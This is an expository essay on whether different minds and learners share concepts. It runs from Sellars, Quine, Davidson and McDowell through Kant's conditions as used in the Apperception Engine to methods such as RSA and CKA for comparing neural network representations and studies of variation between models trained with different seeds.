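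Human colour sensations may not allow a perfect swap. The most vivid yellow is lighter than the most vivid blue, so a person with only those two sensations swapped might report that a lemon looks darker than a cornflower. Different sensations can support the same structure only if both sets are arranged alike.

Wilfrid Sellars made a more basic objection in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Philosophers had wanted the given to be available without any learning and also to justify beliefs, and Sellars argued that nothing could meet both requirements. A bare sensation of green, with no conceptual form, doesn't represent anything as being the case. Like a toothache, it is neither true nor false, so it can cause a belief but can't be a reason for it. Seeing that a tie is green, by contrast, can be a reason for believing that it is green, but only someone who has learned the concept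 of green can see this.

Sellars illustrated the point with a story about John, who works in a tie shop that has just installed electric lighting. John says that a tie is green, but when he takes it outside he finds that it is blue. He learns to say, under the electric lights, that the tie *looks* green. Sellars thought John can report how the tie looks only because he knows what it is for a tie to be green and which kind of light shows its colour properly. This reversed the view of many philosophers, who had treated "looks green" as the basic report and "is green" as an inference from it.

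Some philosophers reply that a belief can be justified because it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer can't give a reason for it. On that view, a sensation without conceptual form can help justify a belief by being part of that process. Robert Brandom, who follows Sellars, answers that someone could train a parrot to say "That's red" reliably in front of red things, but the parrot still wouldn't know that anything was red, because it couldn't infer that the thing is coloured or that it isn't green.

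The two sides disagree about justification, but both can accept that sensations alone do not determine what anyone believes. If Sellars was right, two learners could have identical sensations and still share no beliefs.

### Two astronomers at dawn

The philosopher N. R. Hanson applied a similar idea to scientific observation in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). He imagined the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe on a hill at dawn. Kepler believes the Earth turns and travels around the sun, and Tycho believes the Earth stands still and the sun travels around it. The same light reaches both men's eyes, and both see the sun. But Hanson argued that Tycho sees the sun climb above a fixed horizon, while Kepler sees the horizon drop away from a stationary sun.

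Hanson rejected the view that the two men see the same thing and interpret it differently. He argued that interpreting is a separate activity that takes thought, and neither astronomer has to do it at dawn. He also pointed to drawings that people can see in two ways, such as a wire cube that seems to be viewed first from above and then from below. What the viewer sees changes, even though the lines stay the same and the viewer draws no new conclusion.

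Beliefs have a limited effect on what people see. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used such cases to argue that much of perception is unaffected by a person's theories. Similarly, many people who accept Kepler's astronomy would still say they see the sun come up.

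The history of the two astronomers suggests another limit, which is that observers can agree on every measurement of one kind and still organise the planets differently. Kepler worked out the orbit of Mars from angles that Tycho and his assistants had measured. The two men could share those angles however dawn looked to each of them, but the angles did not show whether the Earth or the sun was moving. In Tycho's system, the other planets circle the sun while the sun circles the Earth. If the distances match, a planet appears in the same direction as it would if the Earth circled the sun. Astronomers needed evidence of another kind, such as tiny yearly shifts in the positions of the stars.

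### Quine's subtraction

Quine accepted that people know about objects only through effects on their senses, but he thought that they start with medium-sized objects they can see and discuss together, rather than building objects out of sensations. Most past sensations are gone, and people mostly remember how they described or thought of things at the time. Without references to desks, stones and other people, he argued, experience would not hold together well enough to be described.

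He explained this starting point by how children learn words. A teacher can correct a child's use of "red" because the teacher usually sees the same red thing. With "ouch", the teacher usually doesn't feel the pain and has to go by a wince or a visible blow. The simplest rule for "square" would be to use it when the image on the retina is square, but the child and teacher would rarely agree on when that was, because a tile that casts a square image for the child casts a skewed one for a teacher standing to the side. The examples of a word have to seem alike to the learner from one occasion to the next, and also from different positions at the same time. Physical squares meet both requirements but square images meet only the first, so people end up talking about the tile rather than the image.

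This kind of training gets people to agree on their words without making them alike inside. Quine compares them to bushes trimmed into the same elephant shape, with different branches underneath. The training also leaves people to add a great deal to what their senses give them. Quine describes a chemist who mixes the contents of two test tubes, sees a green tint and says "There was copper in it." Someone who knew no chemistry would receive the same light but couldn't draw that conclusion. The chemist learned long ago that copper oxide is green, and now goes from the tint to the copper without thinking about the steps between.

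Quine proposed a way to measure what people add. If we study a person as one physical object among others, we can find out which cues reach their senses. Subtracting those cues from the person's view of the world leaves what he called "man's net contribution". This difference shows how far people could change their theories without contradicting the data, which extends underdetermination to everything a person believes.

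We can't subtract the cues from our world view one sentence at a time. Quine compared a theory to an arch, in which the blocks at the base can hold up an overhead block only together. The chemist's remark about copper depends on the green tint, but also on many other sentences about copper, light and test tubes. Describing the cues also takes physics, which is itself part of our world view. Quine accepted this, and borrowed Otto Neurath's comparison of science to a boat that its crew must rebuild plank by plank while staying afloat. His method can help explain how people get from cues to theories, but it can't describe the cues without relying on some theory.

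In his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", Quine returned to the resemblance that Hume had relied on. An animal that has learned to respond to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Quine attributed this to an innate spacing of qualities. Experience can change the spacing, but some of it must exist before any learning, as with any first bias.

People's spacings are similar enough for a child to pick up a word from a few examples. Quine suggested that natural selection explains why these spacings also work fairly well for prediction, since creatures that grouped things badly tended to die before they could reproduce. This partly explains why people expect green emeralds rather than grue ones, but it doesn't justify the expectation, because grouping things by "grue" would have served their ancestors just as well.

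People can also outgrow their innate spacing of qualities. Quine pointed out that a marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists group it with the kangaroo. Innate spacing helps people start with similar categories, but later theories can still lead them to different ones.

### Davidson on conceptual schemes

Quine's subtraction separates a world view from sensory cues. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, rejected any such division between a scheme and the content it organises. He was mainly arguing against the claim that people with different schemes might be unable to understand each other at all. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had suggested something like this about speakers of Hopi and English, and the historian Thomas Kuhn about scientists before and after a scientific revolution. Davidson pointed out that Whorf nonetheless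 explained Hopi sentences in English and Kuhn described old theories in modern terms.

Davidson's argument starts from the premise that people share a scheme if their languages can be translated into each other. A completely alien scheme would therefore need a language that we couldn't translate at all. Davidson asked what would make it a language. Philosophers had usually answered that it would organise or fit either experience or the world.

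Organising a closet means arranging the things in it. A person told to organise the closet itself, and not the shoes and shirts, wouldn't know what to do. In the same way, a language could organise the world only by sorting the things in it, and experience only by sorting events such as losing a button or feeling warm. A language that picks out things like these would be much like our own, and we could translate a good deal of it.

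Davidson then turned to fitting, and argued that to say a theory fits all possible sensory evidence, past, present and future, is just to say that it is true. An alien scheme would then be a language whose sentences are mostly true but untranslatable. But Davidson thought we can't understand truth in a language apart from translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth to give the conditions under which each sentence of a language is true. In English, for example, "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. To state such a condition for a foreign sentence, we have to translate it. So we can't use "true but untranslatable" as a test for an alien scheme.

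The final step of Davidson's argument is open to challenge. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people who permanently had the minds of nine-year-olds. They could never understand some of the truths that adults know, but those truths would exist anyway. Nagel saw no reason to rule out other beings who could understand things that adult humans can't. Davidson's argument may show only that we couldn't recognise a completely alien scheme, not that none could exist.

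Davidson allowed for many smaller differences. One language may have a word with no equivalent in another, and speakers can explain the gap because they can translate most of what surrounds it. He gave the example of a friend who watches a ketch, a two-masted sailing boat, and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The friend may have mistaken it for a yawl, which has its rear mast in a different place. If he has a good view, though, he more likely uses "yawl" for boats that other people call ketches. To choose between these explanations, a listener has to assume that the friend is right about most other things. Davidson called this charity and thought that nobody could interpret a speaker without it.

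The colour sorter in the orchard raises the same puzzle when it labels a green apple a pear. It might use "pear" to mean a green fruit, in which case it has made no mistake, or it might mean what everyone else means and have a false belief about this fruit. Davidson holds that no general principle settles whether such a difference lies in the concepts or in the beliefs. The sorter's output is too limited for charity to help, and it is not clear that the sorter means anything. Davidson's argument is about creatures we can interpret as speakers, so it doesn't guarantee that an arbitrary network shares our categories.

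Davidson did not conclude that everybody shares one conceptual scheme. He argued that if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it makes no sense to say that they are the same. In his later work on what he called triangulation, he argued that communication plays a central part in determining what people's thoughts are about.

### McDowell on experience and reasons

Davidson went on to argue that only a belief can be a reason for another belief, and that sensations merely cause beliefs. John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), agreed that a bare sensation can't justify anything, but he thought Davidson had given the world too small a role in justifying beliefs. If beliefs are constrained only by other beliefs, he wrote, thinking risks becoming "a frictionless spinning in a void".

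McDowell argues instead that perception already involves concepts. When John sees in daylight that a tie is blue, the concept of blue is part of his experience, not something he then applies to a bare sensation. What he sees, that the tie is blue, is also what he goes on to believe, so his experience can be a reason for his belief. This view also avoids Sellars's objection, because only someone who had learned the concept could have that experience.

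Critics objected that people can distinguish far more shades than they have concepts for. McDowell answered that someone looking at a shade can think of it as "that shade", which is a concept even if it lasts only a short time. Infants and animals are a harder case for him, because they plainly see things but, on his view, lack the conceptual abilities that shape adult experience. He had to say that they are sensitive to their surroundings in a different way. Many philosophers find it more natural to suppose that a baby and an adult looking at the same tie share some of their experience.

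Lewis could say that a robot and a person have the same given and organise it differently. For McDowell, a robot without the relevant concepts would not have the person's experience, even if exactly the same light had reached its camera. We could then ask whether the robot would reach the person's conclusions from the same stimulus, but not from the same experience.

### A program built on Kant's conditions

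In *Making sense of sensory input*, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) describe the Apperception Engine, a program that tries to turn a series of sensor readings into a theory of objects and laws. It searches for explicit rules that would generate the readings, and is not a neural network. In *The Apperception Engine*, a chapter in a collection edited by Kim and Schönecker (2022), Evans presents the project as an attempt to use Kant's account of the mind as the design for a learning machine.

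One of their examples has two sensors, a and b, that can each be on or off. Six of the twenty readings are missing.

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| Sensor b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

A theory has to specify which objects exist, which facts are true of them at the start, and the rules for how those facts change from one moment to the next. It also has to reproduce every known reading. A fact persists until an incompatible one replaces it. The rules can't refer to particular objects, so a rule that applies to one sensor applies to every sensor in the same condition.

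The theory must also satisfy four conditions of unity:

- Spatial unity requires a chain of relations between any two objects.
- Conceptual unity requires every property or relation to belong to some constraint, such as the rule that a sensor is either on or off and never both.
- Static unity requires everything true at one moment to obey all the constraints together.
- Temporal unity requires causal rules to connect each moment to the next.

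Temporal unity is the closest of the four to Kant's argument about the ship, because only a causal rule can place one state after another.

Evans and colleagues give three theories that meet all these conditions. In the first, each sensor is a separate machine that repeats the cycle on, on, off, and the two start at different points. The second adds an unobserved third sensor and arranges all three in a ring, where each sensor copies its neighbour's previous state. In the third, the sensors move around three hidden cells, two black and one white, and a sensor is on whenever its cell is black.

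All three theories fill the gaps identically and make the same predictions for a and b at every later time. They differ in what exists and what causes what. If someone could switch sensor a off by hand, sensor b would turn off one step later if the sensors were in a ring, but would not change if they were separate machines. This is a small, exact example of how learners can agree on every new observation and still have different structures.

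The engine looks for the theory with the smallest total of starting facts and terms in its rules. The separate machines total 16, the ring 12 and the moving sensors 17, so it chooses the ring, which has an unseen sensor. As the earlier arguments about simplicity suggest, this preference depends on the vocabulary. In another run on the same readings, Evans and colleagues started the engine with a "grid" to which every sensor had to belong. It found a version of the separate machines and later a version of the ring. By the same count, each totals 15, so the ring no longer has an advantage.

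They tested the engine on five kinds of problem and counted an answer as correct only if every hidden reading was right. It scored highest on cellular automata, rows of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. The engine had to work out which cells were neighbours, and it predicted the next row correctly for 249 of 256 sets of rules. It solved 22 of 30 rhythms and tunes, and 23 of 30 letter puzzles such as "a, b, b, c, c, c, d, d, d, d, e". It scored 85 per cent on problems that combined light and touch sensors, and 90 per cent on problems that involved locating moving objects while they were hidden behind others.

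Evans and colleagues describe the engine's result on the letter puzzles as human-level, based on a rough comparison with a 1986 study in which 25 students attempted a set of such puzzles. The engine also did much better than two small neural networks, but each network had only the one short sequence to learn from. We can't infer much from this about networks with more training, but it does show how much a strong inductive bias can help when data are scarce.

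The team also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table shows the percentage of problems that each version solved.

| Version | Cellular automata | Rhythms and tunes | Letter puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 97.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Conceptual unity removed | 5.3 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Spatial unity removed | 95.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Search for the cheapest theory removed | 96.7 | 56.6 | 73.3 |

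The collapse without conceptual unity follows from how the program stores facts, so it supports Kant less strongly than it seems to. If no property excludes any other, new facts never replace old ones, and a sensor that has been on once stays on forever. Removing spatial unity made little difference. The tests left static and temporal unity in place, and temporal unity is part of the definition of how a theory runs. The experiments therefore never compared learners with and without the idea of cause, which a test of Kant's argument against Hume would require.

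The conditions also rule out fewer theories than one might expect. Evans and colleagues prove that every sequence the engine could receive has some theory that satisfies all four. At worst, the theory gives each object a new hidden state for every moment, which records the past without finding any regularity in it. In the seven cellular automata that the engine got wrong, it found a unified theory that fitted the readings but made a false prediction. Kant's general conditions leave particular laws open, and the engine selects them by searching for the simplest theory.

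The engine also needs another system to sort the raw sensor signals into categories such as "on" and "off", and a person to tell it that these categories exclude each other. Without that information, it could explain a flickering sensor with a theory in which the sensor is always both on and off. Sellars would have recognised the problem, because the input can support a theory only after someone has given it conceptual form.

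Kant argued that nobody could have experience without the categories. If a program uses similar conditions and predicts well, that shows at most that they are useful for certain problems, since another program might do as well without them. Soeteman (2022), in *Artificial Understanding*, extends the engine to follow Kant's text more closely, but a more faithful version would face the same difficulty. Compston (2024), reviewing the collection, says Evans makes the much larger claim that if Kant's analysis is valid, it should be possible to build an AI that is, in some essential respects, a person like us. Baiasu (2022), in *The Challenge of (Self-)Consciousness*, argues that nobody is yet entitled to call such programs cognitive agents. If he is right, the engine's successes are evidence about how to predict sensor readings, and Kant's claim about experience remains untested.

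## How can the internal structures of two minds be compared?

The Apperception Engine writes its theories as readable rules, so anyone can see how the ring of sensors differs from the two separate machines. A neural network has no such rules, only an activity level for each hidden unit, and a brain recording is a similar list of numbers. Two such lists can't be compared entry by entry, because their entries don't correspond. In the 1990s, philosophers argued about whether any comparison was possible, and their argument helped shape a method that neuroscientists now use widely.

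### Concepts as positions

From the mid-1980s the Canadian philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a network's activation space. If a network has three hidden units, its response to any input is three numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space. With a hundred units, the space has a hundred dimensions and the mathematics is the same. After training, inputs that the network treats alike usually produce points that are close together. Churchland took this closeness to be similarity of meaning.

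Churchland's example was a space for faces, which Fodor and Lepore (1999) describe and then attack in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*. Each face is a point in the space, and each dimension measures a property such as the width of the nose. Churchland drew three dimensions but thought people probably use at least twenty. If the space has the right dimensions, faces that people find alike should be close together. If we replaced nose width with the weight of the face's owner, the distances would no longer predict which faces people find alike.

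Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had first objected in 1992, when they asked how Churchland could compare one person's concepts with another's. Their argument has five steps:

1. Two concepts are similar if they have similar positions in the same space.
2. To compare Anna's concept of a dog with Ben's, we therefore have to know whether Anna and Ben have the same space.
3. Two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions.
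4. The relevant dimensions are properties such as nose width, so two dimensions are the same only if they stand for the same property, which is to say that they mean the same.
5. The theory was supposed to tell us when two people's concepts have similar meanings, but it can't begin until we know which of their dimensions have the same meaning.

A defender might answer that a dimension gets its meaning from whatever causes activity along it, so one dimension would mean redness because red things produce that activity. Fodor and Lepore don't object to this, but they point out that the concept of a dog could then get its meaning from dogs in the same way, and its position in the space would no longer matter.

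### Distances in place of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, rejected the third step. They agreed with Churchland that a representation's meaning depends on its relations to other representations, but they thought we could compare those relations without matching any dimensions. Two maps of the same towns may differ in orientation and scale, so that no town has the same coordinates on both. The maps still agree if towns that are close together on one are close together on the other.

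To compare two networks, a researcher gives both the same m inputs and records the hidden activity that each input produces. Within each network, the researcher calculates the distance between every pair of activity patterns. This gives two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances, and the last step is to calculate the correlation between them. The correlation is 1 if the distances rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one list falls steadily as the other rises.

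For example, the distances in one network might be 1 from red to orange, 4 from red to blue, and 3 from orange to blue. In a second network, the same distances might be 2, 8 and 6. Every distance has doubled, perhaps because the second network has a wider range of activity, but the correlation between the two sets of distances is exactly 1.

A third network has distances of 4, 1 and 3, so its red is next to blue and far from orange. The first and third lists both average 8/3. Subtracting that average leaves (−5/3, 4/3, 1/3) for the first network and (4/3, −5/3, 1/3) for the third. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives −39/9, while the squares of either list add up to 42/9. The correlation is the ratio of these sums, −39/42, or about −0.93. The two networks have the same three distances but attach them to different pairs of colours.

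This measure ignores any rotation of the space. The learner in the orchard that stores size and brightness would get a perfect score against the one that stores a and b. The learner that twists the cloud of fruit ring by ring could get a low score against both. A similarity score is evidence about how representations lie relative to one another, but we need other tests to compare the learners' predictions and factors.

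### Four ways to encode a colour

To try the method out, Laakso and Cottrell used 627 readings of coloured samples from a spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength. They reduced each reading to 12 numbers and trained small networks to label it red, yellow, green, blue or purple. The networks received the readings in four encodings, which the researchers likened to the senses of different species:

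- The "real" encoding gave each of the 12 numbers as a decimal between 0 and 1.
- The "binary" encoding wrote each number as eight binary digits, which made 96 inputs.
- The "Gaussian" encoding turned each number into a bump of activity spread over five input units.
- The "sequential" encoding gave only the sample's place in the list, from 001 to 627, as three digits.

The sequential encoding contained no measurements of light. Networks could learn from it because the samples were listed in order of colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on, which made a sample's number a clue to its label.

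Five networks learned from each encoding. Each network had three hidden units and different random starting weights. The correlation between any two networks with the same encoding was above 0.87. Networks with different encodings also agreed well. Correlations were above 0.8 among the real, binary and Gaussian networks, and somewhat lower between those networks and the sequential ones.

The agreement between "species" is less impressive because most of their input encodings were similar. Laakso and Cottrell had expected the encodings to differ, but the distances among the raw inputs correlated at nearly 1 between the real and Gaussian versions, and at about 0.6 between the binary version and either of these. Only the sequential encoding was substantially different. In a second experiment, which used fuller readings and a variation on the sequential encoding, the correlation between real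 and sequential networks was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason. The number of hidden units mattered much less, since networks with between three and ten units had an average correlation of 0.93 if they shared an encoding.

Every network had also learned the same human colour labels, and shared labels can create a high score by themselves. Two networks could each put all the samples of a given colour at a single point, but arrange the five points in unrelated ways. If the colours have about equal numbers of samples, about a fifth of all pairs share a colour and have a distance of zero in both networks. If the standard deviation of the other distances is 30 per cent of their average, the expected correlation is roughly 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3²), or 0.69. With a standard deviation of 20 per cent, it is 0.83. A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't establish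 that two networks match on whether green is closer to blue than to red, because they may match only on which samples have the same name.

Later work suggests that the subject matter also makes a difference. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended the method and applied it to many more small networks. Networks that recognised faces could arrange the faces differently from one another, and their arrangements need not match the resemblances people see. Networks that categorised colours arranged them consistently, in a way that matched the structure of human colour judgements. One possible reason is that a person's name has nothing to do with how they look, whereas colour words divide up a continuous range.

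### Does a shared arrangement mean a shared concept?

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work a "decisive answer" to the 1992 challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied that it answered a different question. Laakso and Cottrell measured a space in which each dimension is a hidden unit and a position on it is that unit's level of activity, whereas the dimensions in a theory of meaning are properties, and a position on one reflects what somebody believes about the thing in question. Similar activity in two brains doesn't by itself show that the two people are thinking similar thoughts.

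In Fodor and Lepore's example, one person places rocks on only three dimensions: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. A second person gives rocks the same positions on all three, but also has a dimension for how animate things are and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. Fodor and Lepore doubt that the two have similar concepts of a rock. This is a good objection to Churchland's idea that we could compare two spaces by finding the smaller one inside the larger. It is a weaker objection to comparing all the distances between concepts, because rocks would be closer to animals in the second person's space and the similarity score would fall. But we would still have to decide how far it could fall before the two people no longer shared the concept.

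People's different histories make that decision hard to avoid. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, two people know very different things about their grandmothers, such as their names, ages and characters. If everything a person knows about a grandmother helps fix the concept's position, the positions in two brains will be far apart. Fodor and Lepore called this the problem of collateral information. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (Calvo Garzón, 2003) argues that Churchland can't use Laakso and Cottrell's networks to solve it, because those networks had learned only the labels of the same 627 samples and so had no differences in background knowledge to overcome.

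The encyclopedia entry goes further and says that the measured similarity between two people's concepts must be very low. That seems too strong, since each person's concept of a grandmother could still be closer to "aunt" than to "dentist". But the entry is right that the problem extends well beyond neural networks, to any theory that defines a concept by its relations to everything else a person knows.

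Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity could take the place of meaning, even if we could measure it perfectly. Being comatose on one's deathbed is much like being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only comatose. A landscape with a tiger in it may look almost the same without the tiger, but an animal needs to respond to the two differently. Churchland's supporters can answer that they want to replace the traditional theory of meaning, not rescue it. Either way, a small distance between two representations can make a large difference to what a learner concludes.

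### Two standard measures

Neuroscientists adopted much the same procedure under the name representational similarity analysis, or RSA. It lets them compare a brain scan with recordings from single cells, or a monkey with a computer program. If Dᵢⱼ is the distance between the patterns for inputs i and j in one system, D′ᵢⱼ is the distance between the patterns for the same inputs in the other, and D̄ and D̄′ are the averages, the usual score is

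RSA = Σ(Dᵢⱼ − D̄)(D′ᵢⱼ − D̄′) / √[Σ(Dᵢⱼ − D̄)² × Σ(D′ᵢⱼ − D̄′)²],

where the sums run over every pair of different inputs. This is the calculation that gave −0.93 for the three colours. Researchers can choose other definitions of distance, and many compare only the order of the distances from smallest to largest. By that standard the first and third networks score −1.

Machine-learning researchers more often use centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed for comparing networks in 2019. Its linear version starts from similarities. The researcher first subtracts each unit's average activity over all the inputs, which is the centring. For inputs i and j, the researcher then multiplies the two activity levels of each unit and adds up the products to get Kᵢⱼ. This number is large if both inputs push the same units away from their averages in the same direction.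 With K′ᵢⱼ as the corresponding number for the other network,

CKA = ΣKᵢⱼK′ᵢⱼ / √[ΣKᵢⱼ² × ΣK′ᵢⱼ²],

where the sums now include each input paired with itself. The score runs from 0 to 1.

A single hidden unit can produce the distances in the colour example. In the first network, its activity could be 0 for red, 1 for orange and 4 for blue. In the second it would be 0, 2 and 8, and in the third 0, 4 and 1. When each network has only one unit, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two units' activity levels.

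| Comparison with the first network | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Second network, distances 2, 8, 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Third network, distances 4, 1, 3 | −0.93 | 0.00 |

Both measures detect the perfect match. For the mismatch, RSA gives a strongly negative value and CKA gives a value just above zero, so a reader who saw only one could be misled.

The two are nevertheless closely related. The neuroscientist Alex Williams points out in *Mind over metrics*, an essay in The Transmitter, that RSA becomes equivalent to CKA once it includes a centring step. If we arrange the squared distances in a table and adjust it so that every row and column averages zero, we get the table of K values multiplied by −2. The factor of −2 cancels in the CKA formula, so applying the formula to two such tables gives the CKA score.

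A recent review cited by Williams counted well over 30 methods for comparing neural activity. Williams separates methods that compare arrangements from those that test prediction. A network that records both the size and the brightness of fruit can perfectly predict the activity of one that records only size, but the second can't predict the first. RSA and CKA, which compare arrangements, give the same score in either direction. Their scores also depend on practical details such as the number of units and inputs. With many units and few inputs, even unrelated networks can get a high CKA score, so some researchers correct for chance before they test claims such as the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that networks converge on a common structure.

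### A high score from a single pixel

Researchers often infer from a high similarity score that two systems work in similar ways. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, tested that inference by building networks they knew to be different.

They trained two copies of an image network called VGG-16. The first was trained on ordinary photographs in ten categories, and the second on the same photographs with one pixel altered, in a place that depended on the category. The second network learned to rely on the pixel. It classified the altered photographs perfectly but did little better than chance without the pixel, whereas the first network did equally well with or without it.

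Dujmović and colleagues chose the positions of the pixels by measuring how far apart the ten categories were in the ordinary network and placing the pixels at roughly corresponding distances on the picture. When they showed both networks the altered pictures, the RSA score was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. It was much lower when the positions were unrelated or inversely related to the ordinary network's distances, and it was also low when the pictures had no altered pixel.

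Dujmović and colleagues found the same thing when they compared networks with a brain. They used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region that helps them recognise objects, and placed a small patch on each picture to mimic the distances between the monkeys' responses. A network that relied only on the patch matched the monkeys as well as one trained on ordinary images.

The experimenters' last study responds to a possible objection, that they had copied the answer into the pictures, which nature doesn't do. This time they placed the pixels without using the brain data, following only the way the categories were nested. Pixels for animate things were close together, and within that group the pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. The resulting network matched human brain responses as well as a network trained on natural images did. Placing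 the pixels at random lowered the score.

In ordinary pictures, many features follow the same nesting. Dogs resemble cats more than aeroplanes in shape, and probably in colour and texture too, so a brain that relies on shape and a network that relies on texture could arrange the pictures alike. Similarly, the colour sorter and the shape sorter in the original orchard both separate red apples from green pears. Their distances would correlate perfectly for those fruits, but no longer would if a green apple were added.

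Dujmović and colleagues don't claim to have shown that hidden features of this kind explain the scores in published studies. To find out, researchers would have to identify the features. But the results are a reason to repeat a comparison using pictures in which the likely features vary independently. The team also recommends using RSA to choose between specific hypotheses, for example by comparing the brain's distances with those that brightness alone would produce.

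Someone who agrees with Churchland might say that the arrangement is the representation, so the pixel network represented the pictures as the monkeys did. This position is consistent but odd, because the resemblance disappeared once the patches were gone.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general doubt about structure in 1928. Bertrand Russell had held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that perception gives people knowledge of the structure of the physical world but not of its other qualities. Newman replied that, if this were so, people would know almost nothing about the world.

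An example with three objects illustrates his reasoning. Suppose we know only that some relation links a first thing to a second and the second to a third. Now take a spoon, the Moon and the city of Leeds. We can define a relation that holds from the spoon to the Moon, from the Moon to Leeds, and in no other case. The three objects now have the required structure, although nothing about them has changed. We could do the same for any structure if we had enough objects, so someone who learns that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure learns only how many things it contains. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman and explained that he had been assuming people also know something about the relations.

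By Newman's argument, similarity scores would be worthless if researchers could choose any relation after seeing the data. Laakso and Cottrell avoided this problem by choosing the relation in advance, using the distance between activity patterns, and by pairing patterns caused by the same input. Their comparison can therefore fail to find similarity, as it does for the first and third colour networks.

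The objection then becomes a question about why that relation is the right one. A hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero may still vary a great deal, which would affect every distance but not what the network concludes. A small difference in activity can decide the output if the weights on it are large. Similarly, Fodor and Lepore argue that if a pattern of activity in certain neurons makes an animal flee, the same pattern in the same neurons might not do so inside a larger brain, because its effect depends on what else those neurons connect to. A good answer to Newman should therefore use distances that the rest of the system responds to. Researchers can test for this by altering the activity and checking whether the output changes.

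### Matching colours without labels

Pairing the patterns by their inputs also gives the comparison a good deal of help. A harder test withholds the pairing and asks whether the distances alone are enough to recover it. Researchers do this with a technique called Gromov–Wasserstein alignment. In its simplest form, it looks for the one-to-one pairing that minimises

Σ(Dᵢⱼ − D′ₚ₍ᵢ₎ₚ₍ⱼ₎)²,

where p(i) is the item in the second system that the pairing assigns to item i in the first. The full version also allows an item to be divided among several partners.

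For the first and third colour networks, pairing each colour with itself gives (1 − 4)² + (4 − 1)² + (3 − 3)² = 18. Pairing red with red, orange with blue, and blue with orange gives zero, a perfect fit that matches two of the colours wrongly. A good fit is therefore not enough, because the best fit must also pair each colour with itself.

Genji Kawakita and colleagues applied this test to people in *Is My "Red" Your "Red"?*. They asked volunteers to judge how similar pairs of colours looked, using 93 colours, and combined the answers into a table of distances for each group. Between groups with normal colour vision, the best alignment paired most colours with themselves, even though the program had no labels and there were about 10¹⁴⁴ possible pairings. The program could not align groups with red-green colour blindness in this way with groups that had normal vision. Similarity judgements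 would therefore distinguish Quine's two men, even if they agreed in using the word "red".

The result is possible only because human colour space is lopsided. If each mind's colours formed an evenly spaced circle, we could rotate one circle against the other and get an equally good fit at every step. Irregularities such as the lightness of vivid yellow make one pairing fit better than the rest.

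This partly answers Newman. It shows that a structure of judged similarities can be rich enough to identify the items in it. But it starts from a relation the experimenters specified, and people had to understand what they meant by "similar". The method also could not detect a perfect swap of sensations like the one between Anna and Ben, because it would still correctly pair her judgements of tomatoes with his.

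Kawakita and some of the same colleagues reported in 2024 that the language model GPT-4 gave colour similarity ratings that aligned well with those of people with normal colour vision, while the older GPT-3.5 did less well. Both models had learned from text written by people who could see, so they had human colour words to guide them, as Laakso and Cottrell's networks did.

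## Do neural networks trained on the same data end up with the same structure?

Researchers can train several networks of the same design on the same data, changing only the random seed, to find out how much of their structure the data alone determines.

### Networks that differ only in the seed

In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every copy started from the same general-purpose BERT and learned from the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the last layer varied. On new test items similar to the training examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

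McCoy, Min and Linzen then used sentences in which shared words are misleading. "The lawyer visited the doctor" has the same words as "The doctor visited the lawyer" but doesn't follow from it. On pairs like this, the copies' scores ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, although they agreed on ordinary new cases. In the training examples, a sentence that repeated another's words usually did follow from it, so a copy could do well by relying on the overlap.

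In *Individual Differences Among Deep Neural Network Models* (2020), Johannes Mehrer and colleagues compared small image classifiers that they had trained from different starting weights to about the same accuracy. The early layers arranged the pictures in much the same way in every network, but the later layers diverged. The arrangement of the categories relative to one another was mostly similar across networks, but the arrangement of the individual pictures was not. This makes sense, because a label such as "cat" contains no information about which cats are most alike.

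Both studies used models that are now obsolete. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained 26 designs from scratch, most of them 50 times with different random seeds. These models were still small, and the largest was the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019.

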